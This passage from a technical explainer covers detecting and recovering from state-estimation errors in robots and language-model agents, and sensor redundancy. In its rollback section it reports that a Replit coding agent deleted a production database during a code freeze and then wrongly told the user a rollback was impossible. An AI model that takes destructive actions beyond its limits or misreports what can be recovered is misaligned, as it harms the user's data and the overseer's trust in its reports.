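Keeping the share of affected runs to 5% requires lowering the false-alarm rate to about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900. For the residual test, the threshold has to rise from 6.63 to about 13.4. At the corridor robot's 25-step marker, this raises the smallest disagreement that triggers an alarm from 1.39 m to 1.97 m, so the test misses more real errors. If a fault adds 1.5 m of error to the estimate, the chance of catching it at that marker drops from 58% to 19%.

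An alarm is also less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a detector flags 76% of failed runs and wrongly flags 24% of successful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 76%, the same as FAIL-Detect reached in simulation. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector raises 76 correct alarms and 216 false ones, so about a quarter of its alarms are correct. If half of all runs fail, about three quarters are correct. The same detector can therefore seem to get worse as the agent improves and fails less often.

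Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If the agent only lists a folder again, even two false alarms per run add little work. If a person has to spend five minutes on each, two per run add up to about 167 hours over 1,000 runs with no real error. Some automatic responses do more harm than the fault they guard against. Hakuto-R's software wrongly flagged a working altimeter as faulty and stopped using it for the rest of the descent.

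A quick second check before any disruptive response reduces the number of false alarms that lead to one. Suppose every alarm triggers a second check that also has a 1% false alarm rate and errs independently of the first. Both checks then raise a false alarm at 0.01% of steps, and only about 2% of error-free 200-step runs reach the disruptive response. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a similar robot monitor, in which a conformal threshold flags unusual observations and a vision-language model then discards the harmless ones, such as an irrelevant change in the scene. The second check also dismisses some real errors. If each check catches 90% of real errors and their misses are independent, both checks flag 81%.

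## Recovering after the estimate has gone wrong

After a check finds an error, recovery may require up to three repairs: correcting the estimate, revising the plan, and undoing what the wrong actions did to the environment. Any one of these can succeed even if the others have not been done.

If a check right after the moves had shown Gemini CLI that the new folder didn't exist, that would have corrected its estimate, but its plan would still have included more work in that folder, and the files would still have been gone. In fact, the agent changed its plan when Gupta asked it to undo everything, but kept its wrong estimate. If Gupta had instead restored the files from a backup without telling the agent, its context would still have placed them in the new folder, and its next command would probably have failed.

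### Repairing the record but not the environment

Errors in a model's context can cause new ones, so one way to try to repair an agent is to remove them from its history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the environment still contains the mistake. In its task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares ended up correct.

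The models got 66% of these squares right when a note added to the history named the wrong entry and gave the right value, compared with 51% when an equally long note contained no useful information. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value all along lowered the score to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history. Both the note and the rewritten history showed the models the right value, but the rewritten history marked the square as done while the grid still held the wrong value.

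The experiment doesn't show that the note helped because it was true. The note also came in a user's message and implied that work remained, whereas the rewritten history implied that the work was complete. And the models lost more on the other squares than on the falsified one, which Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain. But the experiment does show developers that covering up a mistake in the history can leave an agent worse off than doing nothing.

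### How often to look

An agent wastes effort if it checks its environment after every step, but builds on old errors if it rarely checks. A simple model for finding the best interval between checks assumes that each check removes all uncertainty but carries a penalty c, that each step adds q to the variance of the estimate, and that each unit of variance adds a penalty of λ per step.

If the agent looks every n steps, the variance at the start of each step is 0, q, 2q and so on, up to (n − 1)q. These add up to qn(n − 1)/2. Dividing by n and including the cost of the look gives the average cost per step:

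cost = c/n + λq(n − 1)/2

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n = √(2c / λq)

The corridor robot has q = 0.01 m². If the penalty is 1 for each look and 8 per step for each square metre of variance, the best interval between looks is √25, or 5 steps.

| Steps between looks | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
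| 25 | 1.00 |

In this example, looking every step is as wasteful as looking every 25 steps. The waste changes slowly near the best interval, so a designer needs only rough figures. The square root also limits the effect of errors in those figures. If each look takes a quarter of the resources, the best interval only halves.

The same formula works approximately for all-or-nothing errors if q is the chance per step that a false entry gets into the agent's record, and λ is the extra work caused by each step the agent takes while the entry is there. If false entries appear at 1% of steps, a check takes one tool call, and each step built on a false entry takes eight calls to repair, the agent should again check about every five steps.

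The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that money or effort can repair any damage. Neither assumption is true when the next action would delete the only copy of a file, so the agent should check the environment first, even if it checked one step ago. An alarm from a residual test is also a reason to check early.

### Replanning after a few actions

A new observation is useful only if the agent can change its plan in response. In model predictive control, a method from control engineering, the agent plans many steps ahead, carries out the first few, observes the result, and plans again from there. The agent still needs to plan beyond the steps it carries out. For example, a robot that has to turn at the end of a corridor must start slowing down before it gets there.

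The learned world model's error could reach 1.16 m after 50 steps. If an agent using that model replans every five steps, and each observation is accurate, it relies only on predictions that are off by at most about 6 mm.

Replanning too often uses more computation and can also cause failures. If a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, small changes in its estimate may make it switch between left and right until it hits the pillar. A common remedy is to keep the old plan unless the new one is clearly better.

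A new plan based on the same wrong estimate is no better than the old one. In the 95 failed runs, for example, the agents replanned without success.

### Teaching a policy to return

Model predictive control needs a model of the environment. A policy that only copies an expert has none, and its recordings may not show how to recover from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger method fills this gap by having the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe these steps:

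1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. For each state the learner visited, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

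If the learner drifts toward the edge of a road, for example, the expert labels that moment "steer back toward the middle." The next policy therefore learns from examples of how to return.

Plain copying can cost up to H²ε extra over H steps, where ε is the error rate on the expert's own states. For DAgger, with enough rounds and unlimited recordings in each, the bound is

extra cost ≤ uHε_N + a constant

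Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen kind can achieve on the states from all N training rounds. It can be larger than ε because states off the road may be harder to handle. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Suppose H = 100 and both error rates are 0.001. Plain copying can then lose up to 10 points. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 3 points, the first term of the DAgger bound is only 0.3. But if one mistake can ruin the remaining 100 steps, u is 100 and the term is 10 again. DAgger teaches the learner to recover as the expert would, so it helps little when even the expert couldn't recover, which is why it doesn't escape the worst-case lower bound for imitation learning.

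Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. It is more awkward to use on a real robot, because someone has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes, and an expert who isn't in control has to say what they would have done.

### Adding noise to demonstrations

An easier way to record recoveries is to have a computer add small random errors to the expert's steering commands before they reach the wheels. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, and these corrections are recorded. The recording must contain the commands the expert intended, not the disturbed ones, or the learner would copy the added errors.

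Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that one batch of such recordings can be enough. Their result covers systems that would be unstable without control, where ordinary recordings can't rule out exponential growth in error. If half of the recordings contain noise and half don't, the learner's error in use is at most proportional to H times its error on the recordings. The proof assumes that the system and the policies are smooth, the noise isn't too large, and the expert can recover from small disturbances.

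The noise works because it enters the system through the commands, as the learner's later mistakes will. It therefore pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, which is where the learner most needs examples. The undisturbed recordings are also necessary, because noise shifts the expert's average path, and a learner trained only on disturbed runs would copy the shift.

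On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, large enough noise improved performance about as much as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert, including DAgger. When the researchers recorded the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones, large noise ruined the policy. Noise also helped in a test with only 50 recordings, in which a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random noise may not suit robots doing very delicate work, and they do not settle how much an expert's repeated involvement would add.

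### Acting in chunks

In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the environment again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback, meaning that disturbances die out on their own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error shrinks by 10% per step on its own, but the policy has learned the wrong reaction and makes the error 1.5 times larger each time it observes the environment. If it observes at every step, the error changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 per step and grows exponentially. If it observes only every five steps, the error changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.89, over those five steps and shrinks.

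Here a chunk of four steps is just long enough. If each look tripled the error, the chunk would need 11 steps, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the overreaction. The theorem has a threshold of the same form. With chunks longer than this threshold, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's recordings, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in the version of the environment it has implicitly learned.

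The interval formula above assumes that a look always improves the agent's next action. That assumption fails if the agent has learned to react badly to what it sees, so looking less often can be better even when looking uses no resources.

On the tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but observing again after each action helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from acting without feedback rather than from learning to predict further ahead. The arm met the stability condition because a fast low-level controller held it at the position the policy commanded. The running robot had no such controller, and chunking made it fail badly.

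Chunking needs no new recordings, and it is enough when the system is stable by itself. When the system may be unstable, the recordings have to change, and adding noise is a simple way to change them.

Chunking slows reactions. If a robot carries out ten actions per second in chunks of ten, and a cup slips from its gripper at the start of a chunk, the policy won't respond for a second. The average delay for a slip at a random moment is half a second. Chunks much longer than the threshold add little stability, so the designer should keep them short. A separate alarm that can interrupt a chunk would also help.

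### Progression of States

Language-model agents rarely work in a stable environment where errors fade on their own. Luo and colleagues' Progression of States is meant to correct the estimate at every step and change the plan when progress stops.

Each entry in the agent's written record of the environment includes its source and any supporting evidence. The record also includes two kinds of gap, things to find out and things to bring about. The agent works on one gap at a time, such as "the mug is not yet hot", and normally closes it before moving to another.

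When the Belief Sentinel finds a possible conflict in a drafted update, it reports the conflict to the agent, which weighs it against the evidence and revises the draft. Besides checking each update, the Sentinel checks the whole record every 8 steps, or every 32 on one benchmark. The same underlying model serves as both the agent and the Sentinel, so both may have the same misconception.

To recognise when an agent is stuck, which Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, the framework calculates three numbers over the last eight updates:

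- Persistence, P, is the share of gaps open at the start that stayed open throughout.
- Stagnation, S, is the share of updates that made no progress.
- Recurrence, R, measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier version.

It then combines them into a health score:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

The framework calculates P separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the larger value. An agent counts as trapped if its score is 0.25 or less. If the mug stays cold throughout and seven of the eight updates make no progress, P is 1, S is 0.875 and the score is at most 0.125, so the agent counts as trapped. If three updates make progress and the record doesn't repeat, the score is 0.375 and the agent may continue. An open gap alone isn't enough for an agent to count as trapped, because a hard task can take more than eight steps.

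The weak point is the measure of progress. In household and office tasks, a language model judges whether a step helped. In diagnosis tasks, any large enough change in the agent's confidence, up or down, counts as progress, so an agent that grows more certain of a wrong diagnosis appears to be making progress.

Once the framework detects trapping, it adds two constraints to the agent's next choice. The first depends on the pattern of trapping. If nothing in the record is changing, the agent must not repeat the same action in the same situation. If the agent is going in circles, it must break the loop. If the record is changing only in ways that don't bear on the open gap, the agent must return to that gap. The second constraint depends on the kind of gap and requires either new evidence that could distinguish between the remaining explanations or a real change in the environment. The framework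 lifts both constraints when the score rises above 0.25.

In one example, an agent had to explain why an inventory service was slow. It couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for its database or busy with its own processing, and it kept searching logs that fitted both explanations. At step 22, the framework prompted it to look for evidence that would distinguish between them. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, and at step 27 it gave the right diagnosis.

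### What the parts contribute

Luo and colleagues tested the framework on ALFWorld (134 household tasks), LOCA-Bench (525 office and data tasks), RCA-100 (103 software incidents) and ClinDiag (604 medical cases). They also removed parts of the framework to see what each contributed. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for Qwen3.7-Plus, the model with the largest gain on ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Full history only | Best alternative | Whole framework | Without consistency checks | Without trapping recovery |
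|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |

Writing the estimate down isn't enough by itself. On LOCA-Bench, an agent with an unchecked record scored only one point higher than one that simply reread its history. In medical diagnosis, checking the record made almost no difference, perhaps because the patient's condition in these cases doesn't change while the agent asks questions. Many of the remaining diagnosis errors came from a lack of medical knowledge, which a record of the case can't supply.

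Stronger models gained less on ALFWorld. The lead over the best alternative was only three tasks out of 134 with Kimi-K3 and two with GLM-5.3, which could be chance. The gains on RCA-100 remained large for all three models.

The framework also used about 1.8 million tokens per case on RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, five times as many as the agent with only its history. The comparison doesn't control for this difference, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The ablations suggest that not all of it does, since removing trapping recovery cut token use by only 9% but lowered the score by nearly five points.

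### Do agents really become trapped?

Luo and colleagues report that trapping is common, and that on ALFWorld it usually means the agent goes in circles. Song and Cai measured something different, so their finding that agents on ALFWorld left a wrong belief state 97% of the time doesn't necessarily contradict this.

Song and Cai compared the agent's implied state with the true one. Luo and colleagues' trapping score uses only the agent's own record to measure whether it is making progress. An agent that alternates between two wrong ideas leaves a wrong state at every step but is still trapped. Song and Cai also found that agents left successful belief states 82% of the time. An agent that keeps switching between the same right and wrong pictures would score as trapped on Luo and colleagues' measure, so the same behaviour could produce both results.

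An agent can also get stuck even when its estimate is accurate. *ReflexGrad* (2025), which describes another recovery method for language-model agents, examines 33 ALFWorld tasks that an agent failed. In 21, the agent lacked a fact about how the household worked. For example, it could tell that an object wasn't getting hot but didn't know to use the microwave. In another eight, it knew what to do but didn't reach the right place within 55 steps. In the last four, the model that scored its progress kept rewarding irrelevant actions.

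Correcting the state estimate doesn't help an agent that lacks knowledge, because its estimate is already right. The agent needs to learn what its actions do. Finding out how often trapped agents have a false picture would require computing the trapping score and comparing the agent's estimate with the true state on the same runs, which neither study does.

### Checkpoints, rollback and repeated payments

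Progression of States corrects estimates and plans but does not undo the effects of actions. To undo them, a harness can use checkpoints, which are saved copies of a state, and rollback, which returns the system to one of them. The agent's own state (its context and notes) and the environment's state (such as files and databases) need separate checkpoints, and restoring only one causes problems.

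Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 12 and crashes at step 15. The harness restores the context it saved at step 10. The money has left the account, but the restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again. Wang and colleagues warn that current checkpoint systems for agents allow this.

The standard way to prevent duplicate payments in ordinary software is to attach a key to each request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. But an agent restored to an earlier state rewrites its request and may change the wording, so a key computed from the text may not match. It is safer to base the key on something fixed, such as the invoice number. The harness should also keep its list of completed payments outside anything it rolls back, and show that list to the restored agent.

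Pakhomov and colleagues' other experiment shows how much a mismatch between record and environment can cost. It uses AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. The researchers stopped each run just after the agent had changed the database. They then made the agent's record report either success or failure and, independently, kept the change or removed it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there and completed this share of the tasks:

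| The record reports | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the record was true, whether the change had succeeded or failed. Rolling back the database but not the agent's context creates the condition with the worst result, 28%, in which the record shows a change that the database doesn't contain. Rolling back only the context resembles the 38% condition, in which the record shows a successful change as failed, although a restored context would omit the change rather than include it as a failure.

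Claude Sonnet 5 also created duplicates in tasks where the change added a row to the database. It added the row again in 51% of runs when the record falsely showed that the change had failed, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed that it had succeeded. The false message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have made duplicates more likely than a gap in the record would. For GPT-5.5, the results were inconclusive about whether the message affected how often the model repeated its request.

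### Effects that no rollback can reach

A harness can restore its own files but not another company's bank account. When it can't restore the earlier state, it needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a duplicate payment. Compensation rarely undoes the original action completely. A refund may take days and leave a fee unrecovered, and people may have read a mistaken email before the correction arrives.

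Compensation also depends on an accurate record of what happened. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" left the new name in place. Restoring the agent's context wouldn't have changed the name back, and someone would have had to know the old name to do so.

Vanlightly recommends borrowing methods from databases, such as writing each operation to a journal before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and storing backups that the agent can't change. If Gupta is right that Gemini CLI overwrote the files, reversing a journal of its moves would have recovered only one, because the contents of the others no longer existed. Old versions or a backup would have recovered them all.

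### When a restored agent repeats its mistake

Even a complete rollback helps only if the agent then acts differently. In most of the 95 failed runs, a restored agent would probably have repeated its mistake, because the mistake came from its plan or instructions.

Language models can choose differently on a second attempt, so a retry is sometimes enough. If the wrong choice was a slip that happens 5% of the time, one retry avoids it 95% of the time. But if the plan leads the agent to the wrong choice 90% of the time, even three independent retries give it only a 27% chance of choosing correctly at least once. The harness then has to change something besides retrying, such as adding a note about what failed and why.

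The checkpoint must also be older than the error. Suppose the harness saves every ten steps, a false entry gets into the record at step 12, and the agent notices at step 35. The saves from steps 20 and 30 both contain the false entry. An integrity check won't detect it, because the check only tests whether the file has changed since the harness saved it. So a harness that keeps only its latest checkpoint can't recover from errors that stay hidden for long.

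The interval formula also gives a rough idea of how often to save. If the chance of a failure is h per step and the agent notices at once, it has to repeat about half an interval of work after each failure. If a save takes as much work as c steps, the best interval is about √(2c/h). For c = 0.5 and h = 0.01, that is every ten steps. Late detection doesn't change how much work a save takes, but it means the agent has to keep more saves.

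The agent should not decide alone whether to restore. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze. According to Vanlightly, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

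## Redundant sensors and common-cause failure

An agent can recover from a wrong estimate only after it detects the error, and a single sensor often can't reveal the error because the sensor itself may be wrong. A second sensor allows a comparison, and a third can often show which reading to reject. Both benefits shrink when the sensors fail for the same reason.

### One, two and three sensors

Suppose the corridor robot is at 25 m, but its marker reader puts it at 27.9 m. With no other source, the software has nothing to compare that reading with. If a second reader gives 25.1 m, the software can detect that at least one of them is wrong, but it can't identify which. The robot can then stop and wait for help, although a spacecraft landing on Mars could not. The robot will also stop more often than it would with one reader, because a fault in either reader can make it stop. If each reader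 has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 2%.

A third reader that gives 24.9 m resolves the disagreement. The software can take the median of the three readings, 25.1 m. A single faulty reader can never push the median outside the range of the two working ones. The average would be about 26 m, and a larger error would pull it further from the true value.

Let R be the probability that a sensor works throughout a task, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three vote succeeds if all three sensors work or if exactly two do:

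R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99 this is 0.9997, so failures drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. The voting program can also fail, and if it does so once in 1,000 tasks, it causes more than three times as many failures as the sensors do.

Setting 3R² − 2R³ equal to R gives a break-even point at R = 0.5. Below that, the vote is worse than a single sensor, because faulty sensors are usually in the majority. Nobody would install a sensor that bad, but a good sensor can become that unreliable over a long task. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step:

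| Steps | A single sensor still works | At least two of three still work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 5% |

Voting helps most early in the task, while failures are still rare. The average time until the vote fails is about a sixth shorter than the average life of one sensor, so on long tasks someone has to repair or replace a failed sensor soon after the vote shows the fault.

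### A model in place of a sensor

A third sensor may be too heavy or too expensive. Analytical redundancy instead uses a model to predict one sensor's reading from the readings of others. For example, in still air with the wings level, an aeroplane's angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) roughly equals the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. If the nose points up by 2 degrees and the plane is neither climbing nor descending, a reading of 40 degrees must be wrong, even if no other instrument measures the angle of attack.

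The corridor robot can use its step count in the same way. At step 25, its predicted position is 25 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If one marker reader gives 25.1 m and the other gives 27.9 m, the second reading is more than five standard deviations from the prediction, so the software can reject it without a third reader.

The prediction used to check a sensor must not depend on that sensor. If one reader drifts slowly and the robot's Kalman filter keeps moving the estimate toward it, the prediction drifts too, and eventually the healthy reader looks like the faulty one. A designer can avoid this by running, for each sensor, a separate filter that excludes it.

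A model is also usually less precise than a real sensor, so it catches only larger faults. And its predictions can be wrong because of effects it doesn't include, such as slipping wheels or a gust of wind.

### Averaging sensors that share an error

Sensors can also share errors too small to count as faults. Suppose each of n sensors has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

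[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the sensors' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the average is σ²/n, which keeps shrinking as the designer adds sensors. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance levels off at ρσ². At ρ = 0.5, it stays above σ²/2, the variance from averaging two independent sensors, no matter how many sensors the designer adds. The table gives the standard deviation of the average, in centimetres, for marker readers that each have a standard deviation of 20 cm.

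| Readers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 14.2 |

Such a correlation can arise when someone misplaces the marker slightly. Every sensor that reads the marker then has the same error plus a small one of its own, and averaging the readings reduces only the small errors.

The readers' agreement with one another is misleading here because the scatter of their readings doesn't include the error they share. With ten readers at ρ = 0.5, an engineer who judged the average's precision from that scatter would get about 4.5 cm, but the true figure is 14.8 cm.

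Adding a different kind of sensor helps far more than adding more of the same kind. Ninety more readers reduce the 14.8 cm to 14.2 cm. Adding one sensor with the same 20 cm deviation but an independent error reduces it to 11.9 cm, if the readings are weighted properly.

### The effect of a small common share

Sensor faults can also share a cause. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of a fault during a task, and 5% of those faults come from a cause that disables all three at once. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of faults that come from a shared cause.

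The common cause strikes in 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of tasks, and the vote can't help then. That leaves each sensor with a 0.95% chance of an independent fault. The chance that two or more sensors have one is

3 × 0.0095² − 2 × 0.0095³ ≈ 0.027%

The 5% common share causes nearly twice as many failures as the independent faults that defeat the vote. The vote's total failure probability is about 0.077%, which is 13 times lower than a single sensor's. It would be about 34 times lower if all faults were independent.

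With five sensors and a majority vote, independent faults would defeat the vote in 0.0008% of tasks, but the total failure rate would still be about 0.051%. Better sensors don't remove common-cause failures either. If the fault rate drops to 0.1% and the common share stays at 5%, common causes defeat a two-out-of-three vote about 18 times as often as independent faults do. As a rule of thumb, common causes produce most failures of such a vote once their share exceeds about three times the fault rate.

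The 5% is an assumption. Common-cause failures of good equipment are so rare that a designer can seldom measure the real share. Accident reports are a better guide to the causes.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its orientation and motion. The main computer was supposed to switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the two units had identical hardware and software. The standby failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

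Both units were running a program that aligned them before lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, it had kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart a late countdown. The designers left it unchanged for Ariane 5, although it had no purpose in flight. One of its variables depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5. When the program tried to convert this variable to a 16-bit integer, the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The code didn't guard against this, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind.

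The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

The shutdown rule is sensible for random hardware faults, because if one processor breaks, the other can safely take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the whole programme focused on guarding against this kind of fault. But the fault on this flight was a design error, and the rule switched off two healthy units. A third identical unit would also have shut down, because R was zero for every copy on this trajectory.

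The project had simulated the complete flight many times, but with software stand-ins for the inertial units. The Board concluded that testing the real unit with Ariane 5's predicted flight data would have exposed the problem. It recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and that designers should consider software failures when deciding which components are critical.

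### Qantas Flight 72

Redundancy can also fail when only one unit is faulty. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending short spikes of false data. The other two worked normally throughout. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the aircraft's nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured.

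The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the flight computers combined the three angle-of-attack values:

1. They compared all three values. If these were consistent, they used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second value differed significantly from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

This worked for a single spike, but if the same unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, a later one could enter the calculation just as the system stopped using the remembered value.

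Two of the three units were right, so the computers had enough information to avoid the accident. In an invented example where the three angles are 40, 2 and 2 degrees, the average of the first two is 21 degrees, while the median of all three is 2. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit can't affect it.

The faulty unit had also marked the false angles of attack as valid. It had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, and none of its built-in tests could detect this error. Checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch would have helped only if the pitch data came from another unit, because the faulty unit's pitch data were wrong too.

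This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and the ATSB calls the original algorithm very effective in general, so the accident is not an argument against using three sensors. But the two-out-of-three formula describes a real system only if the software follows the majority in every pattern of faults, including brief faults that come and go.

### What each kind of separation protects against

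Designers try to reduce the share of failures that come from a common cause by making redundant parts differ or by keeping them apart. Each method removes some shared causes and leaves others.

| Method | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar sensors, such as a camera and a laser rangefinder | Conditions that defeat one way of measuring, such as darkness | A wrong map that the software uses to interpret both |
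| Physical separation | Local damage, dirt, heat or ice | A design error in identical units |
| Independent power | A dead battery or a voltage surge | Bad software on both supplies |
| Independently written software | One team's coding mistake | A false assumption in a shared specification |

On Ariane 501, moving the two units apart or giving each its own battery would have made no difference. The original developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected only four, so software from a second team might have helped by protecting the one that failed. But the second team would have worked from the same specification for the units, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory by agreement among the project's partners.

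Dissimilar sensors are also harder to compare than identical ones, because they can disagree even when both are working. Hakuto-R's altimeter and motion sensor did so when the lander flew over a crater rim. The designer therefore has to allow for larger disagreements, so more real faults go undetected.

### Cameras and lidar in learned perception

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Fog and darkness affect the two differently, so each should be able to compensate for the other. But a neural network usually combines their data, and it can learn to depend on one sensor.

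Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in recordings of real drives. They simulated sensor failures by removing data. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and falls when it makes more false detections. The third row covers six detectors that combine both sensors and whose scores drop sharply when the lidar fails.

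| Detector | All data present | Lidar lost | Lidar covers only 120° | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (DETR3D) | 34.9 | Unaffected | Unaffected | 0.0 |
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 56.2 | 0.0 | 15.7 | Unaffected |
| Six combined detectors | 66.9–71.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 20.3–24.0 | 53.9–61.6 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

Adding cameras to lidar clearly reduces the six combined detectors' errors when everything works, but the cameras don't serve as a backup. Without lidar, the six find almost nothing, even though all their cameras are working. A detector that never had lidar scores 34.9 on the same images, and the six score below that even when they lose only part of their lidar.

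Park and colleagues built MoME, a system with three decoders, the parts of the network that turn sensor data into detected objects. One decoder uses only camera data, one only lidar data, and one both. For each possible object, a small network called a router uses nearby data from both sensors to pick a decoder. The researchers trained the router on examples in which they had randomly removed one sensor's data. It sends 94% of objects to the combined decoder when both sensors are working, and 92% to the camera decoder when lidar is lost.

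The router matters because the decoders' confidence scores are not comparable. When Park and colleagues instead used the most confident decoder, mAP with all data present was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for an ordinary single-decoder system. The Kalman filter avoids this problem because it expresses every source's uncertainty as a variance, in the same units. *SARFusion* (2026) also chooses among camera, lidar and combined branches for each object, and estimates how reliable each sensor is across the whole scene.

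A simpler remedy is to train one network on examples with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) did this with an existing detector, BEVFusion. mAP rose from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras only and from 56.4 to 64.5 with lidar only. Accuracy with both sensors stayed about the same.

The same training helped much less when sensors sent corrupted data rather than none. Averaged over fog, blur, weakened lidar and misalignment, the original detector kept 75% of its normal nuScenes detection score and the retrained one kept 77%. This score combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties. The network can easily detect a missing sensor and leave it out, but it combines a corrupted sensor's data with the rest as if it were good.

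Misalignment is the closest these tests come to a disagreement between working sensors, since each produces a clear picture but the two don't line up. At the most severe level, BEVFusion scored 0.42 with both sensors, compared with 0.54 with normal lidar data and no cameras. The comparison isn't exact, because if the test shifted the lidar points instead of the images, the lidar-only score would have dropped too. It still suggests that adding a misaligned sensor can be worse than using one sensor alone.

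Systems that combine cameras and radar have a similar weakness, but they rely more on the cameras. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these systems in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, altering one sensor's data at a time. Altered camera images severely reduced performance, while altered radar data had smaller effects. The study is about deliberate attacks, but some of its image blurs imitate dust or dirt on a lens.

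Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of bad radar data partly to filters that remove doubtful radar points, which is useful, and partly to the systems' heavy reliance on camera images, which is a weakness. If radar hardly affects the output, it can't help much when the camera is blurred. Designers can test for this by removing each sensor in turn and comparing the result with a system built for the remaining sensor alone.

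### Screenshots and page structure

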